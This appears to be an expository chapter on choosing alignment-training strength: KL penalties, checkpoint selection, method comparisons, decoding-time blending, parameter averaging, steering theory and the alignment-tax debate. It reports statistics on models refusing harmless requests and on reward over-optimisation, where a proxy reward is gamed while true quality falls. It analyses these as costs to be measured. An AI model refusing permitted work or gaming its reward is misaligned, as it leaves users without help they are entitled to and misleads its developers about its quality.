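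The test's equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests also affect the choice, because real users send far more harmless ones. Suppose 1% of real requests are harmful. Out of 10,000 requests, A would answer 12 harmful ones and refuse 198 harmless ones, B would answer 4 and refuse 594, and C would answer 1 and refuse 1,980. B is now best only if a harmful answer is as bad as 50 to 462 refusals of harmless requests. A developer who thinks a harmful answer is as bad as 10 such refusals would choose C from the test counts, but should choose A for these users.

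A test this small can't settle the choice between B and C. A model that answers 4 of 100 harmful requests could plausibly have a true rate anywhere from 1% to 10%, and one that answers only 1 could have a true rate of 5%. When developers compare many checkpoints, the best score is probably due partly to luck. They can correct for this by testing the chosen checkpoint again on new prompts.

### Measures that training did not optimise

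Developers can't use the proxy reward to choose the checkpoint, because it keeps rising after true quality has started to fall. The training loss has a similar weakness, even on examples held back from training. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* ran DPO for up to three passes through the data and checked the model every half pass. It kept the checkpoint from the end of the first pass, where the loss on held-back examples was lowest, although the model's answers had earned a slightly higher reward after half a pass. The loss measures how well a model ranks pairs of existing answers, not how well it writes new ones.

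A side effect can set the limit instead. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026) adjusted the KL penalty in their PPO runs to keep the divergence below 6 nats, because refusals of harmless requests rose steeply above that level. They would have missed this rise if they had looked only at the reward.

Training sometimes breaks down before over-optimisation appears. In the PPO runs for *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, lowering β from 0.3 to 0.05 raised the final reward, as theory predicts. Below 0.05, the model collapsed before reaching its highest possible reward and ended up worse than at 0.05. The team saw this pattern across more than 20 runs. The warning signs were shorter answers, unfinished sentences and sudden refusals to answer. Even with its final settings, the team ran PPO three times with different random seeds and kept the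 best models. So developers in practice choose a particular checkpoint as well as a value of β.

### Comparing methods on several measures

The same procedure can compare training methods. Janiak's team started with a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model that had been through supervised fine-tuning, and trained versions of it with PPO, DPO and two newer methods, KTO and ORPO. KTO learns from single answers marked good or bad, so it doesn't need pairs of answers. ORPO adds a preference term to supervised fine-tuning and uses no reference model. The team also tested best-of-n sampling with 16 answers per prompt. The results below are for prompts outside the training data, with a normal amount of randomness in the answers.

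| Method | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 58.1% | 1.4% |
| Best of 16 | 45.3% | 1.5% |
| ORPO | 41.6% | 1.7% |
| KTO | 28.6% | 0.9% |
| PPO | 17.9% | 5.2% |
| DPO | 11.0% | 2.2% |

KTO beats supervised fine-tuning, best-of-16 and ORPO on both measures, and DPO beats PPO on both. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, DPO is better than KTO unless a developer considers a harmful answer less than about 0.07 times as bad as refusing a harmless request, which few would.

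Adding a measure can make a rejected method worth considering again. DPO scored poorly for conciseness because its answers tended to be long. PPO struck the best balance between concise answers and refusals that offered the user a helpful alternative. PPO is also no longer rejected on the original two measures if the models answer with little randomness, because it then refuses 0.9% of harmless requests, while DPO still refuses 2.2%. Janiak and colleagues conclude that no method is best at everything.

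The harmless requests were ordinary instructions rather than ones that look dangerous, so the refusal rates probably understate over-refusal. The results also cover only one strength for each method (β = 0.4 for PPO, 0.1 for DPO and 0.5 for the other two), and a different β might have changed the ranking. It would be fairer to test every method at several strengths and compare the best checkpoints from each.

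The measures were not equally reliable. Another language model scored most of the answers, and human annotators agreed with its verdicts about 98% of the time on safety but only 63% on conciseness. A developer has good reason to give less weight to a score that people often disagree with.

### How far the preference data can take a model

Testing many strengths is expensive, so it would help to know roughly where to look. Gao's experiments showed that a reward model trained on more comparisons can support stronger training, but they didn't give a rule for how much stronger. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived one. Let M be the number of comparisons and K the KL budget, meaning the largest divergence from the reference model that the developer allows. The largest possible gain in true quality is roughly

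σ · √(2 · min(K, log(p · M))),

where "min" means the smaller of the two values. σ measures how much the quality of the reference model's answers varies, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt.

The formula comes from a simple model of the problem. Each answer in a large pool of possible answers has a quality drawn independently from the same normal distribution. For each prompt, a random share p of the pool is relevant. People compare M pairs of answers, and whoever picks the pairs knows neither the quality of the answers nor which prompt will come up. The reference model chooses among the relevant answers regardless of their quality.

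This limits the gain in two ways. First, picking the best of n answers uses about log n nats, and the best of n normal draws is about σ · √(2 · log n) above average, so a budget of K nats allows a gain of about σ · √(2K). Second, M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The comparisons give no information about any other answer, so even a perfect choice can't beat the best of those 2pM on average.

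The KL budget should grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If it is smaller, the developer fails to use some of what could be learned from the data, and if it is larger, the model moves further than the data can justify.

Suppose a developer has 100,000 comparisons and p is 1%. Then p · M is 1,000, and the budget is log 1,000, or about 6.9 nats. The largest gain is about 3.7σ. Doubling the data adds log 2, or about 0.7 nats, to the budget and raises the largest gain to only about 3.9σ. To double the original gain, the developer would need a billion times as many comparisons.

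Even 0.7 nats may be too high, because it comes from an upper limit on what any method could achieve. Aouad and colleagues also constructed a procedure that compares every pair within a group of about √(2M) answers and is guaranteed to come close to a lower limit. Its useful budget grows by only about 0.35 nats each time the data double.

Nobody knows p for a real model, so the rule can't supply the first budget, but it can suggest how to adjust an existing one. If quality peaked at 6 nats in tests with 50,000 comparisons, the rule would suggest looking near 8 nats with 400,000 comparisons, which is three doublings. This works only within one training method, because KL values aren't comparable between best-of-n and reinforcement learning.

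### Testing the rule

To test the predicted gains, the researchers used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. A small Qwen model wrote 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and the gold model judged 300 pairs of answers per prompt. They trained proxy reward models with 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. They then used each proxy to pick the best of up to 8,192 answers to 128 new prompts, and recorded the highest average gold score its picks reached.

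For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(log M) accounted for 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain. A curve based on √M accounted for 80.3%, and a straight line in M for 57.1%. The results were similar when the researchers reweighted the answers by the formula for the ideal solution instead of picking the best one. The pattern also held when random noise had changed about a third of the labels, though the fit was slightly looser.

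The experiment is good evidence that the benefit of more comparisons levels off quickly, but weaker evidence for the square root. A curve based on log M itself fitted the smallest proxy almost as well, at 99.0%, and slightly better with noisy labels. The two curves have nearly the same shape over this range of M. With clean labels, however, the square root fitted the larger proxies significantly better.

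The evidence for the budget rule is indirect, because these fits describe the height of the peak, not the KL at which it occurred. The researchers added data only by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons per prompt, so extra comparisons on the same prompts might help less. They haven't yet tested the rule with human preferences or with models whose parameters change in training.

The theory explains why gains stop, but not why quality falls. Its proofs use a proxy that scores each answer at its expected true quality given the comparisons. Optimising that proxy harder would never make answers worse on average, so exceeding the budget would be pointless but harmless. Real reward models systematically overrate some answers, so optimising them too hard also lowers quality.

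### Changing the strength after training

A developer can also change the strength after training, using the blending method of Liu and colleagues, which they call decoding-time realignment. The blend of the reference model ρ and the aligned model π has this formula:

log new(y) = λ · log π(y) + (1 − λ) · log ρ(y) + a constant

In the ideal solution, log π(y) equals log ρ(y) + r(y)/β, plus a constant. Substituting this into the blend gives log ρ(y) + λ · r(y)/β, which is the ideal solution for a KL coefficient of β/λ. Setting λ = 0.5 therefore has the same effect as doubling β, and setting λ = 2 the same effect as halving it.

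Suppose the reference model gives the better of two answers 10% of the time, and that answer's reward is higher by 1. Training with β = 0.5 raises its share to 45%. Blending with λ = 0.5 gives a share of 23%, the same as training with β = 1, and blending with λ = 2 gives 86%, the same as training with β = 0.25.

Blending token by token can fail to match the result of retraining with a different β. Suppose the reference model uses two openings equally often. The first leads half the time to an excellent answer, with a reward of 2.2, and half the time to a useless one, with a reward of 0. The second always leads to a decent answer, with a reward of 1.6. With β = 1, the ideal aligned model also uses the two openings about equally often. Retraining with β = 0.5 would raise the first opening's share to 63%, because the retrained model would nearly always follow it with the excellent answer. Blending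 token by token with λ = 2 leaves that share near 50%, because the reference model and the aligned model both use the two openings about equally often.

The approximation was still useful in the researchers' tests. They trained a model to summarise Reddit posts with β = 0.1, blended it to imitate values from 0.2 down to 0.01, and also retrained it at those values. When a larger language model judged the summaries, the blended and retrained models had similar win rates, and both sets of results showed that β = 0.1 was too high. The two kinds of model diverged as λ rose above 1 on another measure, how often the model gave the preferred summary a higher probability.

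Blending requires running both models for every answer, so the researchers suggest using it to find a promising strength and then retraining only at that strength. They did this for Zephyr-7B, an open chat model that its developers had trained with DPO at β = 0.1. That training had cut its score on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, from 36.5% to 12.7%. From blended versions, the researchers estimated that β = 0.2 would be almost as good for conversation. When they retrained the model at that value, its conversation score fell only from 7.37 to 7.23 out of 10, and its mathematics score recovered to 30.0%.

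The retrained model also had the highest average over six benchmarks, 61.6, compared with 59.2 for the original Zephyr and 59.8 for the model before DPO. But without GSM8K, the mathematics test, the original Zephyr would lead the retrained model by 68.5 to 67.9. An average gives every test the same weight, and adding or removing one test can move the balance point.

### One model with an adjustable strength

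In *Adding Alignment Control to Language Models*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2025) built the adjustment into a single model. They added a new layer before the existing ones, set it to pass its input through unchanged at first, and trained only that layer with DPO. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, this was about 2% of the parameters. To write an answer, the model processes the text both with and without the new layer and blends the results, with λ setting the share of each. This avoids storing two full models, but each answer takes extra computing.

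The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B. Arena-Hard tests answers to difficult user requests. The follow-up score, out of 10, rates replies to the second question in a conversation.

| λ | Arena-Hard win rate | Follow-up score | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.3% | 7.01 | 82.2% | 56.4% |
| 0.5 | 30.5% | 7.53 | 77.8% | 57.3% |
| 1 | 45.1% | 6.70 | 72.7% | 58.4% |
| 1.5 | 50.8% | 5.94 | 69.0% | 59.6% |
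| 2 | 50.3% | 5.58 | 65.5% | 61.1% |

A developer who cares only about the first three measures can discard λ = 2, since λ = 1.5 is better on all of them. If the developer also cares about TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, λ = 2 becomes an option again.

The remaining choice depends on how much mathematics performance the developer would give up for better chat. Raising λ from 0 to 0.5 gains about 5 points of win rate for each point lost on GSM8K. Raising it from 0.5 to 1 gains about 2.9, and from 1 to 1.5 about 1.5. A developer who wants at least 2 points of win rate for each GSM8K point lost should stop at λ = 1. One who expects mostly long conversations should stop at λ = 0.5, where the follow-up score is highest.

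These figures don't apply to other models. Llama-3.1-8B's GSM8K score rose from 57.0% at λ = 0 to 60.7% at λ = 1, then fell to 54.7% at λ = 2. The chat scores may also favour the Qwen models, because the judge was a larger Qwen model.

Zhu and colleagues think the follow-up score fell because their preference data contained only single questions and answers. An extra pass of supervised training on longer conversations reduced the problem, giving a follow-up score of 7.06 at λ = 2. The best strength can also change from one message to the next. Using λ = 2 for the first answer and 0.3 for the second gave a follow-up score of 7.71, higher than with any fixed value in the table.

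### Averaging the parameters

Averaging parameters adds no computation when the model is in use. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* tested this on OpenLLaMA-3B, a small open model. In each round of training, the model wrote 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts and then learned from the answer with the highest reward. Translation and reading comprehension declined as the reward rose, while common-sense reasoning improved at first and declined later. The best place to stop therefore depended on the ability being measured.

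Averaging did better than nearly all the other remedies the team tried, including stopping after fewer rounds, penalising changes to the parameters, and training the model to imitate its earlier self. In separate PPO runs, it also gave a much better tradeoff than KL penalties of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. Mixing in pre-training text, which had worked for InstructGPT, did better than averaging on reading comprehension but worse on common sense and translation, even with four times as much pre-training text as alignment data. The team attributes this to the sample covering only a tiny part of what the model learned in pre-training.

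The team argues that averaging works because two models can solve similar tasks using different features of the text. An averaged model can draw on both sets of features, which are unlikely to fail together. This should help most in the lower layers, which handle basic features that many tasks share. When the team averaged only the lowest 8 of the 26 layers, both reward and benchmark scores improved. A refined version of the method therefore mixes the two models in different proportions in the lower, middle and upper layers.

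The team applied this version to Zephyr-7B. Reading comprehension rose from 37.5 to 38.9, and translation from 36.6 to 37.2. The win rate, the share of answers that GPT-4 preferred to its own, rose from 8.1% to 9.3%. For a newer Zephyr model based on Google's Gemma, reading comprehension rose from 41.2 to 42.5, but the win rate rose only from 11.3% to 11.5%. The chat test has 805 prompts, so these increases amount to about ten extra wins for the older model and two for the newer one. This supports the claim that averaging did not harm chat, but hardly shows that it helped.

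The paper recommends an average share of 0.2, but it isn't clear which model this refers to. According to its formula, 0.2 is the aligned model's share, but a blend that is four fifths the earlier model would be unlikely to match the aligned model's win rate. In Zhu's tests on Llama-3.1-8B, which blended scores rather than parameters, even a share of 0.5 gave a win rate of 9.8% on the same chat test, compared with 17.9% at full strength. The 0.2 may instead be the earlier model's share, so a developer should try giving the aligned model a share of 0.2 and a share of 0.8.

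Any blend also needs its own safety tests, since Hu's blends could lose safety quickly even as their calibration improved.

### What published settings reveal

Published values of β vary too much for a developer to copy one. For DPO, Janiak and colleagues used 0.1, while Zhu and colleagues used values between 0.001 and 0.01. In Zhu's tests with the added layer on Llama-3.1-8B, the Arena-Hard win rate was 10.5% with a β of 0.1 and 25.4% with 0.01. Published settings can also be hard to reproduce. Zhu and colleagues list 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0005 as the values they searched but report using 0.005 for several models, so there is probably a misprint.

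Stopping rules also differ. Zhu's team trained for one pass through the data and Janiak's team for five. The longest *Olmo 3* run stopped for lack of computing power before reaching its balance point.

The reasons for a choice are more useful to other developers than the number itself. Janiak set a limit of 6 nats because of the rise in false refusals, which another team can check for in its own model. Zhu's team says only that it kept the best-performing configuration. If the team used the same benchmarks to choose the configuration and to report its final scores, those scores are somewhat too high.

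The most informative thing a developer could publish is the scores of the checkpoints just before and after the chosen one on the same tests. Outsiders could then see what the developer gave up and work out how much each test would have to count to justify the choice.

### Who should set the balance?

Zhu's team argues that the best strength of alignment depends on who is judging, and proposes letting users set λ, much as they can already set the randomness of a model's answers. The case for this is strongest when the downsides of a choice fall on the user. Someone who wants better mathematics and doesn't mind blunter answers could turn λ down without hurting anyone else.

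But λ changes everything the model learned in that training, including when to refuse. A user who lowered λ to get better mathematics would also get a model more willing to explain how to make a fake credit card, and the victims of any resulting fraud would have had no say in the user's choice.

One way around this is to train separate models for separate goals. Liu and colleagues extend their formula to several rewards, each with its own share:

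log new(y) = (1 − λ₁ − λ₂) · log ρ(y) + λ₁ · log π₁(y) + λ₂ · log π₂(y) + a constant

The developer could train π₁ for safety and π₂ for helpfulness, fix λ₁ at 1, and let users choose λ₂ between 0 and 1. Suppose safety training divides the odds of a harmful answer over a refusal by 148, and helpfulness training at full strength multiplies them by 7.4. Whatever λ₂ the user chooses, the ideal blend keeps the odds at or below a twentieth of their value in the reference model. But every answer requires running three models.

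A business customer often knows who will use the model when the developer doesn't. Even if both agree that a harmful answer is as bad as 100 refusals, they can need different checkpoints. Of checkpoints A, B and C, B is best for a public chatbot with 1% harmful requests. A is best for a company whose staff send one harmful request in 10,000, because A refuses fewer harmless requests and there is little misuse to prevent. The Swiss court that wanted its models to translate violent rulings was in the same position as this company.

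Developers have the resources to test many strengths, and they see misuse across all their customers. But their incentives may be lopsided, because a harmful answer can end up in the news, while the harm from needless refusals is spread over many users who may never complain. A developer that counts only the damage to its own reputation will set w too high and choose C when B would be better for the public.

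The developer could reasonably limit the harm a model may do to other people, business customers could choose an alignment strength within that limit to suit their users, and users could control style and detail. This division works only while the developer controls the model. Many developers of open models publish the versions from before and after alignment training, and anyone who downloads both can blend them to get any alignment strength in between.

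## Must more alignment cost performance?

"More aligned" can mean that a model has had a larger dose of alignment training, or that its behaviour is closer to what people want. The first does not guarantee the second. In the three-answer example, the model trained at β = 0.1 has had a larger dose than the one trained at β = 0.5, but its answers are worth less than half as much.

A model can't match what people want too closely if they want it to be competent, as they usually do. *Alignment and capabilities*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the programmers of a chess system intend it to win, so a version that wins more often is both more capable and closer to their intentions. By this standard, a model that refuses to translate a ruling for a court clerk is badly aligned, however much safety training went into the refusal. "Too much alignment" must therefore refer to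 the amount of alignment training.

### The argument for a peak

The case that a larger dose must eventually make a model worse has four premises:

1. A larger dose moves the model further from its base model.
2. The target of the training omits or misjudges some of what people value.
3. Moving further puts at risk any ability that the training doesn't protect.
4. Each increase in the dose brings a smaller gain than the last.

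The conclusion is that performance, meaning everything people value in the answers, peaks at some finite dose.

This doesn't quite follow. Suppose that as the dose grows, the gains from training approach 10 points and the losses approach 4 points at the same proportional rate. All four premises can be true, yet the total keeps rising towards 6 and never peaks. For the total to peak, the losses must also eventually grow faster than the gains. Even then, the peak could lie beyond any dose that developers use.

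### Distance and diminishing gains

For the ideal solution, the claims about distance and diminishing gains follow from the mathematics. Let t = 1/β, so that a larger t means a larger dose. Then

rate of change of average reward = variance of reward

rate of change of KL = t × variance of reward,

where the variance is over the answers the model gives at that dose. A variance is never negative, so a larger dose never brings the model closer to its reference model. Dividing one rate by the other shows that each further nat of KL adds about β to the average reward. At β = 0.5, another nat is worth about half a point of reward, and at β = 0.1 only about a tenth.

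The same calculation gives the peak in a simple case. Suppose the reward is accurate about what it measures, but each nat also destroys abilities worth c that it doesn't measure. Training should stop at β = c, where the next nat destroys as much value as it adds.

The distance stops growing once the model gives only answers with the highest reward, because the variance in reward is then zero and the ideal solution stops moving. Real training, however, can still change behavior that has nothing to do with the reward.

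*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proved that no method can gain more than σ · √(2 · KL) in reward, the square-root formula behind Aouad's KL budget, provided that very high rewards are no more common under the reference model than in a normal distribution. The first nat of KL can add up to 1.41σ, but raising the KL budget from 9 nats to 10 increases the maximum gain by only 0.23σ. A better algorithm can't exceed this maximum, but the gain can be larger if the reference model produces exceptional answers more often.

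The premise about distance also applies only when alignment starts from a finished base model. *Alignment Pretraining* instead adds synthetic alignment data to the pre-training mix, and reports only a marginal effect on general abilities. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) found that models refused fewer harmless requests when the safety material came earlier in pre-training. Developers can therefore add more alignment data without moving a finished model further.

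### When a flawed target makes things worse

Nobody has a complete alignment target, but training toward a flawed one doesn't always make answers worse. If the target's error is independent of true value, the error can't cause true value to fall. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that true value can even grow without limit in this case, provided that it has no upper bound and that extreme values of both true value and error are rare enough.

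The guarantee fails if the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential curve. A model can then get a very high average reward by occasionally giving an answer with an enormous error, while its KL stays close to zero and its true value is no higher than before training. Heavy-tailed error doesn't seem to be the usual problem. When Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model with Starling 7B, an open reward model, the scores looked roughly normally distributed.

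The guarantee also fails if the error depends on an answer's true value. Suppose a reward model scores excellent and terrible answers perfectly but makes large random errors on middling ones. The highest scores will mostly go to middling answers whose errors greatly raised their scores. Kwa and colleagues suspect that some such dependence explains why quality fell in Gao's experiments.

The value people get from a system is certain to fall when the things they value compete for limited resources and the system's target leaves one out. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) illustrates this with a system that recommends content. People value advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being equally. Because attention is limited, the squares of the four amounts can't add up to more than 100.

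Suppose the system starts with 1 unit each of revenue and engagement and 7 units each of diversity and well-being, a total of 16. Its target includes only revenue and engagement. As it raises those two at the expense of the others, the total climbs to 20, when all four are at 5. It then falls to about 14, when revenue and engagement reach 7.1 and the other two reach zero.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that optimising a fixed target that leaves out something people value does unlimited damage under two conditions. Resources must be scarce enough that no state with an extreme amount of one attribute is good overall, and the omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. A complete target avoids the damage, and a person can also avoid it by repeatedly revising an incomplete one.

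Whether language models meet these conditions is an empirical question. Some goals conflict, such as brevity and exhaustiveness, but an answer can easily be both polite and correct.

### Abilities that training doesn't protect

The claim that distance endangers other abilities is also empirical, and the damage caused by a given gain varies greatly between methods. In experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues, reinforcement learning caused much less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. But when supervised fine-tuning was used to teach a second model the answers of one trained by reinforcement learning, the second model forgot no more than the first.

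Developers can also protect abilities deliberately. *AlphaAlign* (2025) rewards a model for helpfulness as well as safety. Removing the helpfulness reward weakened the model's general abilities, and keeping it did not make the model less safe. *SafeSteer* (2026) compared a Llama model's internal activations on 300 general prompts before and after safety training with the paper's method. The two sets of activations overlapped almost completely in a two-dimensional plot, though such a plot could miss changes in other dimensions.

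Reviews of this research differ on whether some loss is unavoidable. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the remedies still leave a slight drawback. But it defines the safety tax as a loss that safety training "will inevitably" cause, so its definition already assumes that the loss is unavoidable. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) concludes that developers should measure safety and usefulness together and not assume that one must reduce the other.

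### The mathematics of steering

*Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods* (Wolf, Wies and colleagues, 2024) gives the strongest formal version of the argument. Steering changes a model while it runs, without further training. Researchers compare the model's internal activations on pairs of good and bad examples, find a direction that separates the two sets, and add a vector in that direction at several layers. The length of the vector, s, determines how strongly the model is steered.

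Wolf and colleagues measure alignment as the probability of a well-behaved answer minus that of a badly behaved one, so it ranges from −1 to 1. Helpfulness is the probability of the correct answer to an unrelated question. Their proofs rest on three assumptions:

- The change in the model's final layer is proportional to s.
- When a question concerns the target behaviour, the change separates good answers from bad ones by a clear margin.
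- When a question is unrelated, the change acts as random noise on the likeliest answers.

Write B for the model's alignment before steering and P for its helpfulness. Then

alignment ≥ tanh(k · s + arctanh B)

helpfulness ≤ P / (P + (1 − P) · α · (1 + c² · s² / 2)),

where k measures how well steering separates good answers from bad, c measures the noise, and α is a constant below 1 that loosens the limit. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that is nearly straight in the middle, so alignment rises roughly in proportion to s before levelling off.

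Helpfulness falls with the square of s because of how noise affects the odds of a wrong answer. Suppose steering is equally likely to raise or lower the log-odds of a wrong answer by 0.5. This multiplies the odds by 1.65 or 0.61, an average increase of 13%. Doubling the noise to 1 raises the average increase to 54%, about four times as much.

The table assumes that both formulas hold exactly, with k = 0.5, c = 0.4, α = 1, and a model that starts with an alignment of −0.5 and 60% correct answers.

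| Steering strength | Alignment | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.50 | 60% |
| 1 | −0.05 | 58% |
| 2.5 | 0.60 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.96 | 33% |

Raising the steering strength s from 0 to 1 increases alignment by 0.45 and lowers accuracy by 2 percentage points. Raising it from 2.5 to 5 increases alignment by only 0.36 and lowers accuracy by 17 points. At low strengths, halving s halves the gain in alignment but cuts the loss in accuracy to a quarter, so some small amount of steering is worthwhile for a developer who gives any weight to alignment.

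The evidence for this useful range comes from the experiments. The theorems don't guarantee it, because they give only an upper limit on helpfulness. With α = 0.5, the limit at zero strength is 75%, while the model actually scores 60%. With a limit that loose, helpfulness could drop suddenly at low strengths without contradicting the theorems.

Wolf and colleagues steered the base version of Llama 2 13B towards refusing harmful instructions and rejecting racist statements, and steered the chat version the opposite way. A steering strength of 2.5 was enough to reverse each model's behaviour, while the probability of correct answers to questions on law, genetics and computer science fell only moderately. The chat model's programming scores were highest near zero strength. Results were similar for Llama 3.1 8B. On Llama 2, the team confirmed that the final layer changed roughly in proportion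 to steering strength when the strength was low, and that the effect on unrelated answers looked like normally distributed noise.

Steering the chat model towards harmful and racist answers also made it less helpful. So in these experiments, steering itself reduced helpfulness, whether or not it made the model behave better.

A more precise change may affect a model differently from random noise. *EmoRSS* (2026) altered only the activations linked to refusing harmless requests that express strong emotion. The model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, rose slightly, from 58.4% to 60.3%.

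The noise assumption may also not hold for training. Wolf and colleagues show that one step of preference training is equivalent to a small amount of steering. But training takes many small steps and can correct for several behaviours as it goes, so the unwanted effects needn't add up as noise. They think this helps fine-tuning preserve helpfulness better than steering does, but leave the theory to future work.

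### The case for a negative tax

*Alignment Tax*, a reference page on the AI safety forum LessWrong, describes "No Tax" as the best case, in which developers lose no performance by aligning a system. *The case for a negative alignment tax*, a 2024 post on the same forum, argues that developers can do better, because some alignment methods make a system more capable.

Its main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which made models less toxic and much more useful. All the leading developers adopted it, including some that, in the post's view, care little about alignment. Bai's larger models, which improved on several benchmarks after alignment training, support the same argument. The post expresses hope of finding other methods that developers would fall behind without. A follow-up, *Alignment can be the ‘clean energy’ of AI*, compares such methods to solar and wind power,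 which people long dismissed as expensive but are now cheaper than fossil fuels in many regions.

Even when alignment removes an ability, the loss may not matter. In *Against ubiquitous alignment taxes* (2023), beren gives the example of an AI that can plan billions of years ahead. Nobody today would pay for that ability, so restricting it would take away almost none of the AI's commercial value.

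A commenter on the 2024 post raised the most important objection, which is that the model might have been more capable still if labellers had rewarded only helpfulness and ignored harm. The size of the tax therefore depends on the baseline. Suppose a base model scores 50, a model trained only for helpfulness scores 80, and one trained for both helpfulness and safety scores 78. The tax is −28 compared with the base model and 2 compared with the helpfulness-only model.

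The alignment tax can never be negative when measured against the best alternative. Whoever builds the alternative can use any technique that improves performance, including those invented for alignment, and adding a requirement never raises the best achievable score. But to judge whether more alignment training must make a model worse, we should compare the model with its base model, and the post is right that alignment training often improves on the base model.

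Another commenter argued that an agent with goal A becomes worse at achieving A if it must also serve goal B. The authors replied that developers should build other people's goals into the agent's own. Doing so changes the agent's goal, so the reply doesn't refute the point about A. But if A was never what people wanted, they lose nothing when the agent gets worse at achieving it.

### Moving along a frontier or moving the frontier

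According to the post, some techniques can "shift the entire tradeoff curve", though developers will still face tradeoffs afterwards. This curve, also called a frontier, is the set of models that no available alternative beats on one measure without doing worse on another. Using more or less of a given method moves a model along the frontier, while a better method can move the frontier outward.

*Value Alignment Tax* (2026) trained a Qwen model to place less value on power, using supervised fine-tuning and DPO, and saved six checkpoints from each method. For each checkpoint, it compared how much that value changed with how much the model's other values were disturbed. The two methods produced different trade-off curves, so a developer would have to choose both a method and a point on its curve.

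*OPIUM* (2026) gives an example from steering. The table shows how three versions of Qwen2.5-7B responded to 320 harmful requests and 318 harmless ones that tend to provoke refusals.

| Version | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests fully answered |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 32.5% | 56.3% |
| Ordinary steering towards refusal | 14.1% | 38.4% |
| OPIUM | 27.5% | 61.3% |

OPIUM did better than no steering on both measures, though only by about 16 requests on each. But the tradeoff remains, because a developer who wants to cut harmful answers to 14% still has to use ordinary steering and accept many more refusals.

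It is easiest to improve both safety and helpfulness when a model starts well inside the frontier, as an under-aligned one does. GPT-3 could become both safer and more useful because its answers were so far from what people wanted. Near the frontier, improving one means giving up more of the other. *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* (2026) found that existing methods could keep a Llama 3 model more than 97.5% safe only by severely reducing its helpfulness.

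Several other methods also reportedly brought gains on both sides. OpenAI's safe completions made answers more helpful without an overall loss of safety. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) presents GOAL, a method that had the best or equal-best compliance with harmless requests in 13 of 15 comparisons and largely preserved safety and general ability. These results show that the older methods did not achieve the best possible tradeoff, but the new ones may still have tradeoffs that the headline scores don't measure. EmoRSS, for instance, completed more tasks but gave fewer answers that acknowledged the user's feelings.

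A tradeoff can also persist because of how agents are trained, even when their tasks allow them to be both safe and helpful. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) trained agents in many configurations and found that safer ones were consistently less helpful, with one measure accounting for 77% of the variation in the other. Training for both at once produced a result on the same line. Yet the training data included models that scored highly on both, and the simple strategy of gathering information and then offering the user clear options, without acting, usually achieved this.

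The reward model may be part of the difficulty. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) found that reward models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness often did worse than those trained on only one. But the two goals don't always conflict. On tests designed to catch answers that only look helpful, reward models trained on harmlessness beat those trained on helpfulness.

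### A perfect reward and a free dial

If a reward scored every answer to every prompt exactly as people would value it, and training could optimize it without limit, every ability that people value would affect the reward, so none would be unprotected. The model would still move away from its base model and the gains would still shrink, but more training would never lower the average value of its answers.

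A perfect reward would have to cover many skills, since a checker that marks mathematics perfectly does nothing to protect a model's French. Where variety matters, it would also have to score whole sets of answers, because a reward that scores stories one at a time would lead the model to give every child in a class the same story. Even with such a reward, training might still make a network of limited size worse at chemistry to make it better at something people value more.

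Suppose the reward is flawed, but each user can set the strength of alignment for every request without extra computation. The blending method of Liu and colleagues approximates this for language models, and *DeRaDiff* (2026) extends it to image generators. The premise that more training moves the model further then no longer holds, because training makes stronger settings available but the user's chosen setting determines how far the model moves.

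Suppose a low setting scores 80 on mathematics and 60 on writing letters, while a high setting scores 70 and 75. If users need both equally often, the best fixed setting averages 72.5, but a user who changes the setting for each task averages 77.5. Adding an even higher setting can't hurt a user who chooses well, because the other settings are still there.

Each request still has its own best setting for alignment strength, and going above it makes the answer worse. Users also have to recognise which answers are better, and someone who enjoys flattery may choose the setting at which the flawed reward does the most damage.
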